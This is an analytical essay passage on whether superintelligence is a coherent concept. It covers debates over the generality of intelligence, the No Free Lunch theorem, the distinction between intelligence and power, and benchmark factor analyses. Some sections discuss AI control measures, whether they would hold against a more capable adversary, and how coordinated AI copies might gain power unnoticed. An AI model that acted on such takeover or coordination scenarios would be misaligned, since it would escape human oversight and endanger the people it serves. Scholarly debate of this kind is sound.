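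Chilson and Schwitzgebel recommend abandoning the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. They expect systems like those the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savants", which far exceed humans at some things and fall short at others. They think a system that outperforms us in virtually all intellectual tasks is much less likely, because humans will probably keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. The difference in architecture explains why a machine's abilities would be uneven, but not why the weakest of them would be below ours. All of them could rise above the human level and still be uneven. And by calling a system that outperforms us this broadly unlikely, Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the description means something. Their argument refutes the idea of a single score for intelligence, but not Bostrom's definition.

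### Intelligence as a resource

Eric Drexler, who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, argues in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that intelligence is a resource for solving problems, not a being. He also argues that the word has two meanings. We call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. An adult with amnesia that prevents new memories may have great expertise but learn nothing. Learning and doing go together in healthy people, but AI developers typically separate them by training a system before deploying it. They can also run millions of copies of a system and let one model pass tasks to another, so Drexler sees a pool of resources rather than a single entity that has the intelligence.

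This is a good argument against assuming that superintelligence must be one creature with its own aims. It is also a problem for Bostrom's 1998 definition, which required a single intellect. But it does not rule out machines that greatly exceed humans, and Drexler himself writes of "superintelligent-level AI".

A forum post called *The Futility of Intelligence* goes further and argues that the word explains nothing. It claims that if someone says an AI will use its superior intelligence to take over the world, replacing "intelligence" with "magic" loses no information. A commenter replied that "the cheetah won because it was fast" is an explanation, since the cheetah might have won because of a head start. Another asked how anyone could tell ability from luck. If 16 equally competent generals each fight four evenly matched battles, on average one of them will win all four and look like a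 genius.

We can tell by testing the winner on something new. A fast animal should win other races too, and an intelligent general should plan a campaign in unfamiliar country better than other generals would. The word "intelligence" is therefore useful to the extent that success at some tasks predicts success at others.

### Comparisons of strength and size

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks most ordinary concepts apply clearly in some cases and not in others. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), his example is the claim that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother. The claim summarises many comparisons, such as boxing, lifting weights and gripping, and Tyson wins them all. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger if one is the better boxer and the other lifts more. Similarly, Einstein was smarter than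 a toddler, but it may make no sense to ask whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

Alexander accepts that "strength" would be a useless concept if arm strength and grip strength were unrelated. He thinks "intelligence" is a useful concept for humans because people who score well on verbal exams also tend to score well on mathematical ones. Whether machines' abilities are correlated in the same way is a statistical question that a definition cannot settle.

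Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parodied this objection in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, an April Fools' Day paper "proving" that machines can never be larger than humans. They argued that "human-level largeness" has no meaning because size could mean height, weight, volume or some complicated combination of them. They added that any future machine will surely be larger than humans by some measures and smaller by others. In a footnote, they conceded that lamp posts already exceed human size in narrow dimensions.

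The joke works because a cargo ship is larger than a person by every one of these measures, so it shows that a comparison can be clear even when there are many ways to make it. But the joke doesn't establish that AI is like the cargo ship, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that AI is more like the lamp post, which is taller than a person but thinner.

### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

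A related dispute is about the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Yann LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people think their own intelligence is general only because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them (Fast Company, 2025). His favourite example is chess. Humans lack the memory to search many moves ahead, and a $30 gadget can beat them, as he remarks in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

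Demis Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. By "general" he meant that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared brains and large AI models to Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

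Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, they have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that gives an answer for every combination of 40 yes-or-no facts has to cover about a trillion combinations. Most such rules follow no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorising each answer separately, which would take about 35,000 years at one answer a second.

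The answer is correct, but it makes humans look more limited than they are in practice, because hardly anyone would want to learn a rule without a pattern, and grammar, chess and physics all have patterns. Hassabis's definition, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, an old laptop running a suitable learning program could also learn anything computable. In that sense of "general", no superintelligence could be more general than the laptop. Garfinkel and colleagues' parody includes a similar argument, that humans have "universal largeness" because they can always climb onto one another's shoulders.

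Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. Hassabis grants that real systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues are willing to suppose that brains are roughly Turing machines. LeCun does not reject superintelligence. He told Manyika that machines will someday be as intelligent as humans "in all domains". He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because it assumes nothing about whether human intelligence is general.

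### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

LeCun also bases his case on the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet used in 2017 to argue against an intelligence explosion. A small game shows how the theorem works. Three face-down cards are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and a player wants to find the 3 by turning over as few cards as possible. If all six orders are equally likely, every method that never turns over the same card twice takes two turns on average.

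Now suppose the numbers always run in sequence, either 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. A player who turns over the left card and then, if necessary, the right one needs 1.5 turns on average. A player who starts in the middle always finds the 2, then has to guess between the other two cards, and needs 2.5 turns on average. The first method is now better because it exploits the pattern in the cards.

According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods perform equally on average over a finite set of problems if and only if every problem is equally likely and shuffling the values in any problem produces a problem in the set. The six orders of the cards meet this condition, but the two sequences do not. Igel and Toussaint add that only a negligible share of possible sets meet it, and that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to. For example,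 neighbouring points on a map usually have similar heights, so shuffling all the heights on a map of the Alps would produce something unlike any real landscape.

A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that, on average over all possible distributions of data, no method of classifying new cases beats random guessing. But the real world is not such an average, as Yudkowsky's example of the biased coin showed. David Wolpert, who helped prove the original theorems, warns in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) against reading them as support for treating all problems as equally likely. He concludes that nobody can justify a method without assuming something about the problems it will face.

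The theorem supports LeCun's claim that no system can be good at every conceivable problem. But it has no bearing on whether a machine could beat humans at every problem humans care about, because those problems are a small and highly patterned subset.

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. They argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. That is true only if it divides the energy equally. It could give half to one task, a quarter to another, an eighth to a third and so on, and every task would get some. Tasks also overlap, so effort spent on one need not take away from another. Learning algebra, for example, makes a student better at both physics and chemistry.

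### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with a different goal. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do certain tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks include everything, everything important, or only what humans can do. They reject each definition as impossible to achieve, inconsistent or impossible to measure. For instance, they call Hassabis's definition inconsistent because it describes human abilities as general.

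They propose instead the concept of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning intelligence that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

They have given up generality but kept superhuman performance. Their range of human tasks is wider than Bostrom's, because "any task" allows no exceptions, unlike his "virtually all domains". But their definition is easier to meet in another respect, because the system only has to be able to learn to surpass us.

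They argue that AI systems should specialise, so the one that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its developers designed and trained it for that one purpose. Training a model on many tasks can make it worse at some of them if they compete for the same capacity. Kelly similarly cites the engineering rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once.

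Both arguments compare a generalist with a specialist, whereas superintelligence requires a comparison with humans. Suppose a specialist machine scores 99 on a test of protein folding, a generalist scores 90 and the best human scores 60. The generalist scores lower than the specialist but is still superhuman. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a combined system might match the specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. A definition based on performance would count that system as a success regardless of how its parts divide the work.

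The objection about weights also applies to Goldfeder and colleagues' own measure. One system might learn a language in an hour and surgery in a year, and another might do the reverse. Which adapts faster depends on how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument. But the choice would affect any attempt to measure progress, because it determines which skills to test.

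### Ranking systems without a single scale

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He pointed out that a machine could exceed humans in all the relevant dimensions of intelligence, which would make it smarter than a human even by Kelly's standards.

An example with three domains shows why this works. The scores are invented.

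| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 73 |
| System B | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 50.5 |

System A leads humans by at least 10 points in every domain, so its weighted average is at least 10 points higher whatever the weights. A also wins if only the best score counts, or only the worst, or under any other formula in which a higher score in one domain never lowers the total. The domains don't need comparable units, because the result depends only on who is ahead in each. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rival scoring models would give different sizes for A's lead over humans, but A would be ahead under all of them.

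System B is the kind of machine they expect. It wins whenever the third domain has less than 60% of the weight and loses whenever that domain has more than about 64%. In between, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split between the other two domains. B also loses if only the worst score counts. That is sometimes the right rule, since a surgeon with unsteady hands shouldn't operate, however brilliant their diagnoses are.

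Russell adds that a machine would not need to be better than us at every mental ability to be smarter in the sense that matters. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, "smarter than a chimpanzee" would then be meaningless, but Russell points out that chimpanzees still survive only because humans let them. The example shows that a ranking can be clear even when neither side is better at everything, because chimpanzees would come out ahead only if we gave enormous weight to short-term memory. It is less clear that intelligence alone explains why chimpanzees depend on humans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think power is what matters, could attribute that dependence to everything humans control.

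### Which definitions survive

Definitions of superintelligence that require a distance on a single scale have no meaning unless someone specifies the tasks and their weights. "Twice as intelligent as a human" is one example, and Chalmers's requirement that a machine be as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse is another. Fortune (2026) describes the superintelligence that Sam Altman expects as smarter than all humans combined, which also leaves open how to combine them. Eight billion people can search a forest faster than one person, but they can't necessarily write a better poem. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying how many experts work together, for how long and with what technology.

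The objection doesn't affect definitions that concern one ability, such as being better than any human at programming, or definitions that require being better than any human in every domain on an agreed list. Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" is close to the second kind, but it allows exceptions, so the weight given to each domain matters again.

The weights given to different domains matter less when a system trails humans in only a few of them. Suppose it leads by 30 points in 95 domains and trails by 20 points in five others. Humans have the higher weighted average only if those five carry more than 60% of the total weight, so on average each must count for more than 28 times as much as each of the others. Someone might defend such weights if the five included raising children and keeping the peace. That would be an opinion about what is important in life, which people can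 debate without first measuring intelligence.

The number of exceptions also depends on how finely one divides the domains. System A's 70 in the third domain might be the average of 95 on one task and 45 on another. If those tasks count as separate domains, A trails humans in one of four and no longer dominates. With fine enough divisions, humans will nearly always do better at something, and researchers already find such cases by altering images until a classifier fails. Treating everything as one domain, on the other hand, brings back the single scale. Bostrom's definition therefore works only with domains of roughly ordinary size, such as medicine or law.

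People also have to choose the domains in advance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that mastery of chess seemed a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it. If people lose interest in a domain whenever a machine wins, the remaining "domains of interest" will always be those where humans lead, and no machine could qualify as smarter than humans.

Finally, "humans" could mean average people or the best person in each field. A machine that scored 80 in both physics and music would beat an average person who scored 60 in each. It might still be a worse physicist than Einstein and a worse composer than Beethoven, though no human has matched both.

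## The view that power, not intelligence, is what matters

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue for asking how much power AI will have instead of how intelligent it will become, because a machine that beat humans in every domain might still control nothing. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society and remained tools.

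### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

They start with a popular chart on which intelligence rises from animals to humans and then to self-improving machines. Like Kelly, they doubt that intelligence has a single scale. Their main objection is that the chart tracks intelligence, while AI's effects depend on power, which they distinguish from capability.

Human bodies and brains have changed little since prehistoric times, yet modern humans can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this growth in power to knowledge, tools and technology, and say that in a sense we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had none. They regard AI as another such tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

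Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps: growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and the powerful systems then act against human interests. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment, making a system's aims match human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first step instead. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can limit how much power AI systems get.

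Narayanan and Kapoor mostly recommend ordinary engineering methods, such as giving a program access only to the files it needs, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either approve decisions without checking them or slow the system down until a less safe competitor won. They expect companies to control AI mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They also expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

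The history of tools supports less of this than they suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, asks how people developed technology if not through intelligence. Unchanged brains cannot explain why we are more powerful than our ancestors, but our power may still have depended on them. If two fields get the same rain and only one gets fertiliser, the fertiliser explains the better harvest, but neither field would grow anything without rain. Earlier tools also needed a person to use them, whereas AI systems can use tools themselves.

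Another objection in the same reply is that comparing AI with people who use AI makes the human side win by definition, because any improvement in AI counts for both sides. A person who can always accept the AI's answer need never do worse than the AI, but that doesn't show that the person contributes anything. Suppose an AI diagnoses 95 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor overrules it in ten cases. If the AI was right in eight of those and the doctor in two, the pair gets only 89 right. Patients would do better if the doctor never overruled the AI, even though she has the final say.

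### Tasks where humans may be near the ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They attribute this to speed, and think few important tasks are like chess. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

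Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many other tasks humans already perform close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the error that remains because the outcome is partly random. Nobody, however intelligent, can correctly predict a fair coin more than half the time on average. They give two examples of such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either, especially teams of humans with simple software.

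Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid progress. He agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. In 1980, he argues, professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with better ways of combining their forecasts later improved on them. Anyone who had taken the pundits or the superforecasters to be the limit would have been wrong.

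A reader of the AI Futures Project objected that great minds seem to bunch near a limit, since Einstein does not appear far beyond Aristotle even though the world's population had grown enormously by Einstein's time. Another reader suggested that the human pelvis limits the size of a baby's head and therefore of its brain. If so, the bunching reflects a limit that machines don't have.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had never meant that forecasting accuracy has a fixed limit, since better polling improves election forecasts and AI may help train human forecasters. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, needs little calculation, so trained people with simple tools can extract almost everything useful from the data. This version of their claim is more plausible but harder to refute, because an improvement that AI makes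 possible also raises human forecasters' scores.

*AI and Its Consequences* gives a 60% probability that AI will meaningfully outperform most trained humans at forecasting by the end of November 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median public forecaster but still trailed superforecasters by about 20%. The institute extrapolated that the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. A tie would not settle the dispute, because it could mean either that both had reached the limit of forecasting accuracy or that AI was about to overtake. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction fails only if AI then pulls clearly ahead.

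Other tasks have plenty of room for improvement above the human level. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%. It also mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Neither success seems to depend on fast reactions, so speed doesn't separate the two kinds of task as neatly as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

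Most of the evidence on persuasion doesn't test their prediction, which is about people acting against their own interests. They point out that subjects in many tests had nothing to lose, and that one of the tests with more at stake asked people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most debates, but people also lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The same reply mentions suicides linked to chatbots, where the harm is extreme, but these cases include no comparison with a trained human.

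### Whether people can withhold power

Alexander agrees that monitoring and access limits are useful while AI is close to the human level, and that they buy time to find something better. He doubts they would hold against a much more capable adversary. A good password stops ordinary criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still check whether their staff are loyal, which is closer to alignment than to control.

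Alexander also thinks the least cautious users will determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, which adopt new software slowly, but Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals deciding to adopt it. This weakens the idea that people will withhold power from AI, because no single body can withhold it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. This is a large gap in an argument about power, because armies can give a machine more direct means of affecting the world than almost anyone else can.

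Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified parts of the argument. In May 2026, they clarified that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Against attackers they rely on resilience, meaning defences spread across society instead of a single barrier around the technology.

The larger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 they said this would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The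 missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But the original essay claimed that its argument would apply however fast AI methods improved, and Narayanan's condition weakens that claim.

### Patel's Stalin example

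Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. By that standard, he adds, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

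Defining intelligence as skill with abstract concepts avoids this result but loses the connection with power, since physicists do not run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power is even less correlated with this skill than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers isolated and rewarded strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because he has authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Patel allows that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But companies are training AI for tasks such as coding, and he doesn't think getting better at those brings much power.

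The Stalin example counts against a loose version of the definition but not against Legg and Hutter's. In most of the environments their score covers, Stalin would have had no party, police or army. A fair test would give him and other people the same starting position in each environment. He might do well in those that reward intrigue, but we have no reason to expect him to come first in medicine or physics.

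Patel's observation about physicists also doesn't show that intelligence contributes little to power. One reader of his blog asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Suppose gaining great power requires being in the top tenth of the population for each of four unrelated traits, say intelligence, charm, ambition and luck. One person in 10,000 would qualify, or about 800,000 people worldwide. Their average intelligence would be around the 95th percentile, and the most intelligent person alive would have a one in a thousand chance of being in the top tenth for the other three traits. Intelligence would then be essential to gaining great power, even though the most powerful people would rarely be the most intelligent.

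### Automated firms and coordinated copies

Patel argues that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals, because intelligent people benefit those around them. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore does not conclude that humans are safe. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking the rest of the world.

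Trevithick's story can support either side. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since he supplied the capability and others got the power, as the owners of an automated firm might. But those owners would depend on systems that made every decision, and they could gradually lose their influence without anyone taking it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that organisations can do without people to this extent. In the subtitle of their essay *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

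The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervision to remain human work because human supervision is profitable. If AI supervisors caught more errors at lower cost, the same market forces would favour replacing the humans. A law could still require human supervisors, but then the law rather than the market would be keeping people in control.

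Another reply is that Patel's account of power is less reassuring than it seems. If power comes from cooperation, an AI could get much of it by cooperating with copies of itself. A commenter on Patel's essay imagines thousands of nearly identical copies that understand both physics and people and pursue the same goals. Human groups have to combine the abilities of different people, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them, but the copies would not need such a leader. A reader on the blog adds that AIs face fewer barriers in communicating with one another than with humans.

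Stalin depended on officials and soldiers who could in principle refuse an order. A ruler served by copies would have less to fear from refusal, so this is a real difference between human power and the power AI might acquire. However, copies cannot give one another everything that Patel counts as a source of power. If a million copies agreed that one of them should be president, that would not make it president. They would need people to grant them authority, or enough control over weapons and supplies to do without it. The argument also depends on copies keeping the same goals when given different tasks, and on nobody noticing them coordinating.

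### Whether the distinction makes superintelligence incoherent

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Separating power from intelligence doesn't show that superintelligence is incoherent. Saying that a brilliant scientist in prison has almost no power assumes that we can recognise her as brilliant. Likewise, the claim that a very capable AI need not become powerful makes sense only if "very capable" means something. Narayanan and Kapoor use this idea themselves when they discuss keeping "arbitrarily capable" systems from gaining power. Their charge of incoherence has to rest on the separate objection that intelligence has no single scale. That objection does not affect definitions based on beating humans in every listed domain.

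Superintelligence is also a coherent concept when AI is compared with people who use AI. The standard then rises with each new system, a problem Genewein and colleagues avoided by limiting their experts to the technology of 2010. But a rising standard still has a clear meaning, and chess programs already meet it in chess, because a human partner no longer improves their play.

The distinction between intelligence and power means it does not follow that a machine will take control simply because it is more intelligent than we are. The machine would also need access, authority or people's help, and anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain how it would get them. Getting them may not be difficult, because if AI systems do good work, people may give them all three without being tricked or forced.

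## Whether the abilities of AI systems fit on one scale

Scott Alexander's defence of the word "intelligence" relies on the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If AI systems show the same pattern, a single number can summarise how able each one is. Researchers have checked for this pattern by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as the tests.

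### How researchers find a general factor

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the method to Charles Spearman. In 1904, Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed a single hidden variable, g, to explain this. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they show no such tendency. As an invented example, suppose a school gives its pupils four tests and finds these correlations.

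| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Geometry | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

To measure how much the four tests have in common, a statistician first rescales each test's scores to have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so the total variance is 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from pupil to pupil, provided the squared weights add up to 1. Here each test gets a weight of 0.5, and the sum has a variance of 1 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.6, or 65% of the total. If the four tests were unrelated, no component would account for more than 25%.

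The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. In this example it adds the two language scores and subtracts the two maths scores, which separates pupils who are better with words from those who are better with numbers. It accounts for 20% of the variance, so a single number describes these pupils fairly well but leaves out a real difference between them. Krakauer reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test data.

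A large first component shows that scores rise together but doesn't explain why. Spearman suspected that the cause was a kind of "mental energy". Krakauer cites Godfrey Thomson's rival explanation from 1916, that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. The first component would be large even though nobody has a general ability. Scores might also rise together because abilities help one another develop, as reading helps a child learn history.

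### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed its method. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where S is a curve shaped like a stretched letter S, rising from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one two units above it should score 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

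Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations of model and benchmark. They say that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula still fit the scores well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some of its errors formed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test. On a test that includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

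A formula that assigns each model only one capability cannot show how many are needed to explain the data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* therefore applied principal component analysis to the same scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembled a general factor. The analysis then compared the other components with those from random data of the same shape. Only the second came close to being distinguishable from noise.

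That second component gave positive weights to tests of working independently, such as operating a computer or running simulated office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last. The component does not measure overall ability, so GPT-5's low score did not mean it was a weak model.

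Correlations between pairs of benchmarks also suggest a strong general factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models on two tests. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicted its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicted its rank on another coding test.

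### One underlying ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many abilities that developers have to improve separately, but developers fund work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

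Both explanations predict nearly the same benchmark scores. One company might spend its whole budget on one general ability, while another divides the same budget among coding, mathematics and science. If each company's new models beat its previous ones in all three subjects, someone who sees only the scores can't tell which company is which.

Differences between developers are more informative. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as a little evidence for the contingent explanation. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat stronger evidence, although this training might improve other abilities too. The same company can make progress in both ways.

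### Whether time and size explain the general factor

A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so including both could inflate the correlations between tests. The best check is to compare each model with what was normal when it came out. Krakauer did this for 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of mathematics. In the original scores, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. Models that were unusually good at one benchmark for their date were therefore usually good at the others too.

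Krakauer also believes that the general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers specialising their models instead of simply making similar ones larger. This is plausible, but seven models is a very small sample. His significance tests show that each group has a general factor, but they do not show that the two factors differ in strength, and they did not confirm a second factor in either group.

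Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs, in which gaining one ability weakens another, is partly a product of his method. After he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the general factor is a nearly equal-weighted sum of the scores, so removing it forces what remains of each model's scores to add up to about zero. A model that is then above average on one test has to be below average on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern among the pairs may still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and coding.

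Model size is another possible explanation, since scaling laws suggest that larger models will do better at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models, by far the largest of these samples, on 19 reasoning tasks. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then used a statistical model that included size and an S-shaped curve like Epoch's. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

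That conclusion is too strong. An S-shaped model without size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up because of the curve rather than size. The three factors were also free to correlate with one another, and a general factor could account for those correlations, as John Carroll believed it does in people. When Kearns allowed for size in a simpler way, the average rank correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The new model predicted results on unseen tasks slightly better than an existing method, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Even if size explained the whole factor, it would be a cause of general ability rather than a reason to deny that general ability exists.

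### Adding people to the comparison

The evidence for a single scale is much weaker when the comparison includes people. Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single ranking of people and models can fit both results. Researchers who added several groups of people to the benchmark data, from average adults to committees of experts, therefore estimated four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. They interpreted these as solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, completing long tasks independently, and performance on older question-and-answer tests.

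By August 2026, the best models were probably ahead of every human group in science. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts. On long independent tasks, they roughly matched a skilled generalist. Hardly anyone had given the older tests to recent models, so those tests allowed no useful comparison.

These positions are uncertain, because the data covered only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. The analysis did not settle on one set of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for example that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The model adds the four abilities together, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The researchers also tried a model in which a task requires every ability at once, as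 surgery does, but it never reached a stable answer.

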